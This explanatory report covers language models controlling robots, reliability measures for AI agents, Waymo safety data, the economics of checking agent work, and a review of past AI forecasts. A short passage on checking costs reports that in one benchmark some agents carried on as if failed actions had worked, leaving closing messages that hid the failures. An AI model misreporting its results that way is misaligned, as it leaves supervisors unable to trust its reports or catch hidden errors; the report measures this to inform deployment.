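In these tests, Astra chose positions for the gripper, and ordinary software worked out the joint angles. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared this method with other ways of using the same model on a real two-armed robot. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object in one container. In the harder one, it had to find a named object among three and put it in the correct container out of two. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

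Astra succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes when it steered the robot from camera images. When it wrote a conventional control program in advance, the program succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. The program usually found the right object but failed almost every time on odd shapes such as clamps, which its code did not handle. When Astra only chose from a list of ready-made motions, using text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of the easier scenes.

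The last method is closest to the division of labour that Gajewski and Gervet have in mind, and it did worst. The preset motions may have been poor, and a modern vision-language-action model would be a far more flexible controller. Still, the result fits Understanding AI's objection, because the model did best when it could observe the effect of each movement and adjust its plan.

The models that show this flexibility are slow. Claude Opus 5 once took seven minutes to put a block in a covered bowl, while a specialised robot model took seven seconds. An attempt to have Astra control a four-legged robot's walk directly, at 50 commands a second, lasted five seconds. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot requires about 83 decisions a second, but the language models they tested could make fewer than one every two seconds.

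Better software can recover some of the lost time. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve test in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. New tools let the model adjust the arm's speed and send several commands at once. With the same model, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, the average cost fell from $164 to $13, and successes rose from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10. Code written in advance avoids the delay altogether. In *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization*, an agent's first program for a set of simulated robot tasks succeeded in 30% of trials. After repeated testing and revision, the program reached 70% and ran without calling the language model.

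### LeCun's and Hurst's doubts

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that text is the wrong material to learn from. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* cites his estimate that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models. In January 2026, LeCun said that the makers of humanoids did not know how to make their robots smart enough to do useful work. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, whose robots move bins in warehouses, goes further and says it is fundamentally flawed to believe that more training data will solve the problem. He expects it to take ten years for robots to do useful work in homes. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that humanoids able to take over people's manual jobs are at least decades away.

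LeCun's comparison counts raw visual data, much of which is repetitive, since a child sees the same kitchen thousands of times. It also doesn't explain why Astra was so much better than earlier language models at moving blocks. Astra had no special robot training, according to Huxiu, though it had become much better at building 3D models on a computer, so some spatial skill evidently can come from digital work. But putting a block in a bowl is far from useful work, and Haoxiang You, a Yale doctoral student who was impressed by Astra, told Understanding Robots that it was "currently" not very useful for robots.

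Pete Florence, who runs the robotics company Generalist, had worried that robot models owed all their generalisation to the language model underneath. GEN-1.5, which the company trained on large amounts of physical data, made him less worried. When asked to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, the model removed the paper first without being told to.

That example doesn't show where the ability came from, because a general language model could also work out that the paper had to be removed. The covered bowl that took Opus 5 seven minutes was Robocurve's version of the same task, which it ran the day after Generalist's announcement. GEN-1.5's physical training more clearly provided the ability to do the task in seconds.

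### Knowledge of objects and control of contact

RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, separates general knowledge from physical precision better than most benchmarks do. One task is to arrange number tiles to make the largest possible number, and another is to insert tubes into a rack. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra did very well on the tasks that needed general knowledge and struggled with the precise ones, while the best specialised models did the reverse. Astra briefly led the ranking because the benchmark had enough general-knowledge tasks, and a few more precision tasks might have put a different model first.

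The same split appeared in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, where language models wrote code for the robot and a separate controller kept it balanced. Newer models did much better overall. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, scored 71.0. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models placed five dishes in total across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it had squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

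A language model can learn from text that a dish is fragile, but text contains little about how hard a particular hand should press on it. Cameras can partly make up for this, as Physical Intelligence showed when its robot spread peanut butter without force sensors, but they help less when the fingers hide the object. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, told the Hindustan Times that robotic hands still can't match the sensitivity of human ones, which can find a single grain of sand by touch. According to Second Thoughts, a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some companies have fitted thousands into a robotic fingertip, but the sensors don't survive heavy use.

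Robots will therefore need data from physical contact even if language models keep improving, but language models can make that data easier to obtain and use. The researcher Lingxiao Guo gave Astra recordings of a real robot, and the model built a matching simulation, with estimates of the objects' physical properties. Toropov reports that one engineer with a coding agent can now build a conventional control system in a couple of evenings, a job that used to take several engineers several months.

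## Why a high success rate can still fail in service

A robot that puts a block in a bowl 95% of the time does well in a test but would fail too often for a production line. Before putting a system to work, a buyer needs to know how often it fails, how much damage a failure does and whether anyone will notice. Buyers can't learn this from most benchmark scores, which average single attempts and count every failure the same, whether an agent fails to save a file or deletes the whole folder.

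### Failures per day

Suppose an office gives an agent 20 tasks a day. If every task is equally likely to fail, independently of the others, the chance of a day without a failure is the success rate raised to the 20th power.

| Success rate per task | Chance of a day without a failure | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 1 day |
| 99% | 82% | 5 days |
| 99.9% | 98% | 50 days |

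An improvement from 95% to 99.9% looks small on a leaderboard, but it means one-fiftieth as many failures.

Real failures are not independent. If the agent always fails at the same one of its 20 daily tasks and completes the other 19, its success rate is still 95%, but it fails every day. The office can at least learn which task that is and have staff do it instead.

Clustered failures are more dangerous when many machines run the same software, because they can all make the same mistake. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 driverless taxis run by Waymo. Some had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo had already changed the software, but most of the reported incidents happened after the date it gave for full deployment of the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.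 Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. Encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part of city driving, so an average over all trips would barely reflect the fault.

### Succeeding on every attempt

To measure consistency, researchers run each task several times and estimate the chance that k attempts all succeed. They call this measure pass^k:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

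Here n is the number of attempts at a task, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts at a task, its pass^3 is 84/120, or 70%. When k equals n, a task counts as solved only if every attempt succeeded. A similarly named measure, pass@k, requires only one success in k attempts, so it rises as k grows, while pass^k falls.

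*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70% of single attempts and completed 61% of the tasks three times in a row. With an independent 70% chance on every attempt, it would have completed only about 35% three times in a row, so it must have failed mostly on the same tasks each time. Agent S3 with GPT-5 was less consistent, completing about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times.

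More recently, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced 507 customer service and staff support tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. A program then checks that the agent changed the right records and no others. Each model attempted each task 20 times. The last column below divides the second figure by the first.

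| Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all 20 attempts | Share of successes on tasks it always completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are almost tied on single attempts, but Astra repeats its successes more reliably. A manager who saw Astra complete a task once could be fairly confident that it would do so again, while one success from Kimi K3 would be only weak evidence that it would succeed the next time.

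Measuring consistency can reverse a ranking. In *Bank-World* (2026), which has 25 banking tasks, a Grok model completed 20 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only one task in all eight. A Claude Opus model completed 17 at least once and six in all eight.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also looked for the causes of inconsistency. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, but removing this randomness improved two of three smaller models and made the third less reliable. Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers spelled out what counted as success, the share of tasks completed three times in a row rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

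Benchmarks usually restart every attempt from an identical screen, but screens vary in office work. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's score from 61% to 56%, so pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, probably overstates how consistent the agent would be in service.

### The rule of three

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. If a system fails at a rate p, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record can't exclude with 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is

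p ≈ 3/n

If an agent succeeds in all n trials of a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. An agent that completed all 361 of the usual OSWorld tasks could still fail about one task in 120, or one every six days at 20 tasks a day. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time.

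Robot tests are usually much smaller. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a robot with 20 successes in 20 trials could have a true success rate as low as 83%. (The rule of three gives 85% because its interval is slightly less strict.) According to the survey, trials with the same equipment or operator may not be independent, in which case 20 of them provide less information than 20 independent trials would. This kind of calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the work the system will do, but no office's work is a random sample of OSWorld tasks.

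### Miles needed to show that driving is safe

Showing that a serious failure is rare requires a very large test. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

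A realistic fleet of self-driving cars will eventually have a fatal crash, and its developers will want to show that it is safer than human drivers. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take a hundred cars around 500 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The same demonstration for injuries would take 161 million miles, because injuries are far more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before their release.

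Waymo announced in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. The exact figure, 271.3 million, is close to RAND's requirement of 275 million miles, which applies only to a record without deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them.

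The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 183 instead of 1,024. It reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about three instead of 58. Waymo has passed RAND's 161 million miles, and the improvement is far larger than the 20% that RAND assumed.

A large improvement is also easier to prove. If driverless cars prevented 80% of deaths, about 580 million miles of driving would offer a good chance of showing that they were safer than people. (This estimate uses RAND's death rate and a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.) Waymo has driven nearly half that distance, so researchers may know within a few years whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

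Independent researchers have confirmed the general result with older data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers on crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer. The reduction was 71% in Los Angeles but 35% in San Francisco. IIHS could not calculate rates for Zoox or Cruise because neither company published its mileage.

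Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas, without motorways or much snow, and combines many versions of the software. The results don't apply to other companies' systems, such as Tesla's, which METR estimated to be improving far more slowly than software agents. Within those limits, Waymo's record is much better evidence of reliability than any benchmark score, but Waymo could collect most of that evidence only by putting the cars into service.

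### Speed and reliability of robot arms

A robot that always finishes may still be too slow, and a fast one may drop things. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, measures both with a time-to-success curve:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

T is the time a robot takes to move one item from one bin to another, and F(t) is the share of items it moves within t seconds. If the robot loses an item or a person has to stop it for safety, T is infinite. The curve of F(t) therefore levels off below 100%, and the gap is the rate of failures the robot can't recover from. An ordinary success rate is the value of F(t) at a single time limit, such as 30 seconds.

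Arkhangelskiy tested four policies on wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries, and compared the policies with people operating the same robot remotely. The averages below count each undelivered item as four minutes.

| Operator | Average time per item | Runs with a safety stop |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10.5 seconds | – |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 seconds | 4.2% |
| π0.5 | 77.7 seconds | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 seconds | 2.0% |
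| SmolVLA | 165.8 seconds | 18.6% |

The best policies were about seven times slower than a person, and someone had to stop them in roughly one run in 24. All four policies used default training settings, so a company that tuned one for its own bins could probably do better.

The top policy depended on the statistic used. GR00T moved the most items within 30 seconds, while ACT was the most likely to beat a person's time on an item. ACT's curve crosses those of GR00T and π0.5 because ACT finished some items quickly and took very long on others. A warehouse with a steady flow of parcels might prefer the better average, while one that has to send someone over after every safety stop might prefer ACT.

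Arkhangelskiy also criticises the usual practice of judging robots on 25 or fewer trials per condition. In a survey of 13 well-known robotics papers, the typical number was 10 to 20, and none reported confidence intervals. Estimating a success rate to within five points takes about 380 trials, and *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 356 per policy. Comparing whole curves needs fewer trials. With 25 runs per object, it was usually possible to tell GR00T from ACT this way, but GR00T and π0.5 were too close to separate.

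More trials don't help if the conditions change between them. Moving the bins to the other side of the camera changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 points, much more than the difference between the two leading policies.

### The cost of checking and repair

An agent that often fails can still save money if its mistakes are cheap to find and fix. Suppose a worker checks every result and redoes the failed jobs from scratch. Using the agent is then worthwhile if

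success rate > (cost of the agent + cost of checking) / cost of doing the job by hand

Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort, cost $7.39 and took about 15 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0. The median task takes a skilled person about 96 minutes, which would cost $64 at an assumed wage of $40 an hour. If checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes, which costs about $13 at that wage, the agent has to complete at least 32% of the tasks to break even. If checking takes an hour, it has to complete at least 74%.

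The relevant success rate is strict completion, which is lower than Astra's partial score of 75.0%. Checking time has only recently come to matter more than the model's price. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, more than the worker's wage for the whole job.

The formula assumes that the worker finds every mistake. With 20 minutes of checking and a 50% completion rate, the agent would save about $11 per job. If one job in 40 contained a hidden error that later cost $500, the saving would disappear. Such errors are a real risk, because Li, Ko and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the database. Sometimes the agent carried on as if a failed action had worked. A worker who reads only the agent's closing message would miss these failures, so the worker has to inspect the records, which takes longer.

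### When supervision, undo and retries are enough

Offices cope with human mistakes by reviewing work, restoring old versions and trying again, and the same methods can make an unreliable agent useful. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry a failed task up to five times. When a simulated user explained what was wrong, the share of tasks that Kimi 2.5 completed three times in a row rose from 36% to 63%. When the model learned only that it had failed, the share rose to 50%. But the simulated user had information from the benchmark's checker, whereas a real supervisor would have to find the mistakes unaided.

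Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89% of the customer service tasks, and in all 20 on 11%. If a company could reliably recognise the correct result, it could get a lot of work out of this fairly small model. But the researchers reset the database before each attempt, which a company can't do after refunding the wrong customer.

Retries therefore suit work where mistakes are easy to see and reverse and a delay does little harm, such as writing code with good automatic tests. Someone has to approve payments, messages and permanent deletions before they go through.

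A collision cannot be undone, so supervision has to prevent it. Constant human supervision is hard to maintain. IIHS notes that people who monitor partly automated cars get tired from the monotony and often trust the system too much. An office worker checking an agent that fails once in 50 days could develop the same problems.

Waymo's cars instead contact a remote helper when they are unsure, which the company says has helped it expand safely. This approach depends on the car detecting that it needs help and on the helper giving the right answer. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and contacted a helper to check whether the bus's signals were active. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the helper wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

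## How forecasts built on benchmarks have turned out

Enough AI forecasts have passed their target dates to be compared with results. Some predict a score, such as the best result on OSWorld at the end of a year. Others predict use in the world, such as the number of driverless taxis a company will run. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who expected AI to improve very fast were clearly right, but that the growth, job losses and upheaval others forecast have yet to appear. The record only partly supports a simple version of this view, in which forecasts of scores were too low and forecasts of use were too high.

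### Forecasts of scores

On 30 November 2024, the website AI Digest opened a survey and asked what the best score on OSWorld would be at the end of 2025. The best score at the time was 24.5%. The survey had 421 respondents when it closed on 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The median forecast was 60%, and the outcome was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

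Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it, so the median forecast was too low by either 6 or 13 points, depending on which figure is used. The July 2025 revision of the tasks may account for some of the difference. Respondents with low forecasts tended to think OSWorld required skill with images, which language models were bad at. Epoch AI considers this argument overstated, because agents can do much of the benchmark without the graphical interface.

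AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) treats August as the deadline and finds that progress was about a month behind the forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% on 29 September, and Agent S3 reached 70% on 3 October with ten attempts at each task.

A reader objected that the forecast was about the original OSWorld, while the results came from OSWorld-Verified. Scores on the two versions can differ by more than the three points by which Sonnet 4.5 missed the forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the original and 36% on the revision, while OpenAI's Operator scored 38% on the original and 31% on the revision. The reader estimated that the best agent would have scored about 56% on the original, which would make the forecast a clear miss.

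People who forecast later had more information. In June 2025, the median forecast for *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, was 72.3%. That almost exactly matched the outcome, but only 11 people had contributed, so some of the accuracy was probably luck.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes the strongest case that forecasts were too low. In October, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the evidence comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of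 the public, which Todd joined in August 2025.

The table compares these forecasts with the results. Cybench uses cybersecurity competition tasks, SWE-bench Verified uses real software problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro uses programming contest problems.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 60% (AI Digest survey) | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | End of 2025 | 72.6% |
| OSWorld 65% (AI 2027) | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | About 62% in September, 70% in October |
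| OSWorld 72.3% (Metaculus) | June 2025 | End of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench 62% (AI Digest survey) | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | End of 2025 | 82% |
| FrontierMath 40% (AI Digest survey) | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | End of 2025 | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified 88% (AI Digest survey) | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | End of 2025 | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified 85% (AI 2027) | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| FrontierMath 32% (Todd) | 2025 | End of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
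| LiveCodeBench Pro 23% (Todd) | 2025 | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

The two FrontierMath forecasts show how much the forecaster matters. The survey's respondents correctly expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd later expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. AI Digest had recruited its respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, and half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts of scores were about right overall, so Todd's "almost everyone" doesn't describe them.

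Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also hadn't realized that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%.

In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already be proved too low but not yet too high, because the best score on a benchmark can still rise but never falls. The gaps in mathematics and programming are far too large for the timing to change the conclusions about them.

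### Office agents and humanoid robots

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, said that AI employees with their own memories, roles and login details would be working inside companies within a year. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) called this "dead wrong" a year later, but it didn't count how many companies had such agents, so its verdict is mostly an impression. AI 2027 was more cautious about adoption than about benchmark scores. It predicted that computer-using agents in mid-2025 would "struggle to get widespread usage", and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) judges this correct.

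Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, said in January 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner, and a year later that it was "nearly here" (Goldman, 2026, *A year ago, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the 'ChatGPT moment' for robotics*). In March 2025, he expected humanoid robots to be in wide use in less than five years, starting in factories, where the tasks are well defined (Reuters, 2025, *Nvidia CEO*).

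At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said humanoid robots would match human-level ability "this year," according to TechSpot (2026). He also acknowledged that fine motor skills are hard to develop because robots lack touch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says robots are AI immigrants*. Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026) describes a humanoid at the same show performing a preprogrammed wave for a crowd with phone cameras.

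With less than a month of the year left, humanoids are far from human-level ability at most physical work. In unfamiliar homes, Figure's robots completed 56% of their trials on three chores they had practised. The forecast is loose enough, though, that someone could defend it by pointing to the two humanoids that have run 100 metres faster than any person.

Elon Musk has said Tesla will start selling its Optimus humanoid robot in 2026 (Fortune, 2025). That deadline hasn't quite passed. A sale would be weak evidence that the robot was useful, because the buyer might still need a remote operator to control it.

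### Self-driving cars and Brooks's scorecard

The record on self-driving cars is longer. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 forecasts that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some of them seven years earlier, and none of the 18 had come true by January 2026. According to *Promises are cheap* (Marcus), Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020. In October 2025, he said Tesla would have 500 in Austin by the end of the year. Tesla had started there with 30, each with a safety worker on board, and by November it planned to double that number. Musk also wanted to expand to six more cities by the end of the year, but Tesla reached none of them.

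Waymo, by contrast, promised to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did. Companies can forecast deployment accurately when they are predicting the next step of a service that already works.

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to review them every year until 2050. Many give an earliest date. For example, he predicted that a robot able to physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would appear no earlier than 2028. In January 2026, he saw no sign of a general-purpose solution, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026).

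A "no earlier than" forecast is safer than one that names a date, because it stays correct if the event comes decades later or never. Brooks also predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in the first nine months of 2025, so the prediction is almost certain to be correct, but Brooks still says he was far too optimistic.

Brooks's prediction most at risk was that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of stops before 2032. He admits that Waymo offered something that looked and felt like this in San Francisco eight years early, but he doesn't count it as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and the cars don't always stop where passengers want. Remote help does weaken the business case, which depends on saving the cost of a driver. But the 2018 wording allowed for a service in a restricted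 area, and most readers at the time would probably have accepted Waymo's as driverless. It is fairer to say that the prediction underestimated how soon such services would be in use.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives: 18 self-driving milestones | About 2017 | By the end of 2025 | None by January 2026 |
| Brooks: driverless taxis with free choice of stops, no earlier than 2032 | January 2018 | 2032 or later | Close equivalent in San Francisco in 2024 |
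| Brooks: robot helping elderly people physically, no earlier than 2028 | January 2018 | 2028 or later | None in sight in January 2026 |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Missed |
| AI Digest survey: $16 billion revenue for three AI companies | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | End of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| AI 2027: computer-using agents struggle to spread | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | Correct, by its authors' own grading |
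| Clinton: AI employees inside companies | April 2025 | April 2026 | Missed, in Futurism's judgement |
| LEAP panel: AI assists with 4% of work tasks | 2025 | End of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Musk: 500 robotaxis in Austin | October 2025 | End of 2025 | Target cut to about 60 |
| Musk: Optimus on sale | By December 2025 | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Huang: humanoids match human-level ability | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Far off in early December |

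### Where the pattern breaks

Several forecasts of benchmark scores were too high, including both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. The AI Futures Project found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted, though Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

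Almost all revenue forecasts were too low. The survey's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains about $3 billion of the $14 billion error. Even AI 2027 forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

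People were adopting some AI products faster than forecasters expected, even while desktop agents were attracting few users. The AI Futures Project cites Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Revenue is an indirect measure of use, since it doesn't show what customers do with the product or whether it works.

The forecasts that overestimated progress the most were about cars and robots, and nearly all of them came from executives with something to sell. Most forecasts of scores and revenue came from panels and surveys, so it is hard to tell whether physical deployment is especially easy to overestimate or company leaders are especially prone to overestimating. Todd suggests that when AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis within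 one year would have been wrong even if he had allowed three times as long, until 2022.

### Why scores moved faster than use

Developers can practise on anything with a fixed list of tasks and a scoring rule. Some of the survey's respondents argued that SWE-bench scores would rise quickly because AI companies employ people to improve them, but their forecasts were too high. Physical Intelligence's quick success with Holson's household tasks showed that the same can happen in robotics, although a robot trained on a particular chore is still far from being a product.

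The gap between test results and real work is clearest in the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours on METR's tests by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it did so in April. But Naam finds from records of real work inside OpenAI and Google that AI manages far shorter tasks than AI 2027 and extrapolations from METR's tests predicted, and that this shortfall is growing.

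Jobs also include work that benchmarks don't measure. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiology would disappear as a profession within five years because computers would read scans better than people. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports Hinton's explanation that faster and cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He had also based his idea of the work on one former student, who only interpreted scans and never talked to anyone. Hinton estimates that regulators have since approved about 100 AI systems for reading scans, so his forecast was more accurate about the technology than about the job.

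New technology takes time to spread even when it works. Brooks thinks people confuse the speed of research with the much slower speeds at which companies deploy a technology and economies adapt to it. A robotaxi company has to build cars, obtain permits, and clean and charge its fleet. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open. It operated in five US cities at the end of 2025 and planned to add five more in 2026. It would then have to grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to disprove Brooks's prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028.

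Forecasters also have less data on use than on scores. The survey invited respondents to give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, compared with only 58% for revenue.

### Loose wording and selective memory

Whether some forecasts count as correct depends on how generously they are read. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that forecast as missed. The AI Futures Project described AIs in 2025 that "function more like employees", and judged its own description fairly accurate. The two claims are nearly the same, and a coding agent that makes substantial changes by itself could count as fulfilling either.

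State of AI Report (2026) counts as correct its prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake its American rivals on a major leaderboard. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on a web development leaderboard in July. The report acknowledges that this lead was on one kind of task, but it was enough to meet the prediction as worded.

The forecasts that people remember are also an unusual sample, because a near miss, such as a Metaculus median that was off by 0.3 points, attracts little attention. AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions about AI. By August 2026, five of its 12 predictions had come due, and only the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had proved correct. Three of the four misses were about work. This fits the pattern, but loud predictions tend to be bold and therefore more likely to fail.

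Bold predictions can also carry little risk for the people who make them. In April 2024, Musk expected AI to be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he said AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, offered to bet a million dollars against each forecast and received no reply.

Deadlines distort the sample further. An optimist's forecast that something will happen by 2025 can be judged in 2025. Sceptics often name a distant date, as Brooks did when he said a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048. Such a forecast can be proved wrong at any time before that date, but it can't be proved right until then. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about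 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, so that forecast already looks too slow, while equally distant forecasts that turn out to be accurate can't be confirmed for decades.

The forecasts about humanoids also can't all be checked at the same time. Brooks predicted in March 2025 that the dexterity of robots in service would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, which can be checked six years earlier.

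## How expectations change after failures in service

When a system fails in service, its owner and customers have to decide whether to keep using it and how much to expect of the next version. A deployment failure happens when a system in service doesn't do what its users relied on it to do, or when its owner withdraws it because the work costs too much or carries too much risk.

### Four causes of failure

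Suppose a travel company uses an agent to book hotel rooms, and a customer arrives to find no reservation. There are several possible explanations:

- The skill is missing. The agent can't operate the calendar on a booking page at all.
- The skill is there but unreliable. The agent picks the right dates four times in five.
- The surroundings differ from the test. The agent does well on the websites in its benchmark, but this hotel's site puts the month before the day.
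- Cost, access or trust gets in the way. The agent can make the booking, but the hotel blocks automated visitors, or the customer refused to give it a card number.

The customer can't tell these failures apart, and news reports often don't distinguish them. But they need different remedies and have different implications for the next hotel, customer and model.

### How far one failure should move a belief

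Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The new belief in an explanation H, after a failure F, is

P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / P(F)

P(H) is the probability given to H before the failure, P(F | H) is how likely the failure would be if H were true, and P(F) is how likely the failure was overall. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the travel company's first booking.

| The agent is... | Chance that a booking fails | Belief at the start | After one failure | After a failure, then a success |
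|---|---|---|---|---|
| dependable | 1% | 50% | 2% | 6% |
| skilled but unreliable | 20% | 30% | 26% | 62% |
| unsuited to this hotel's site | 80% | 15% | 51% | 31% |
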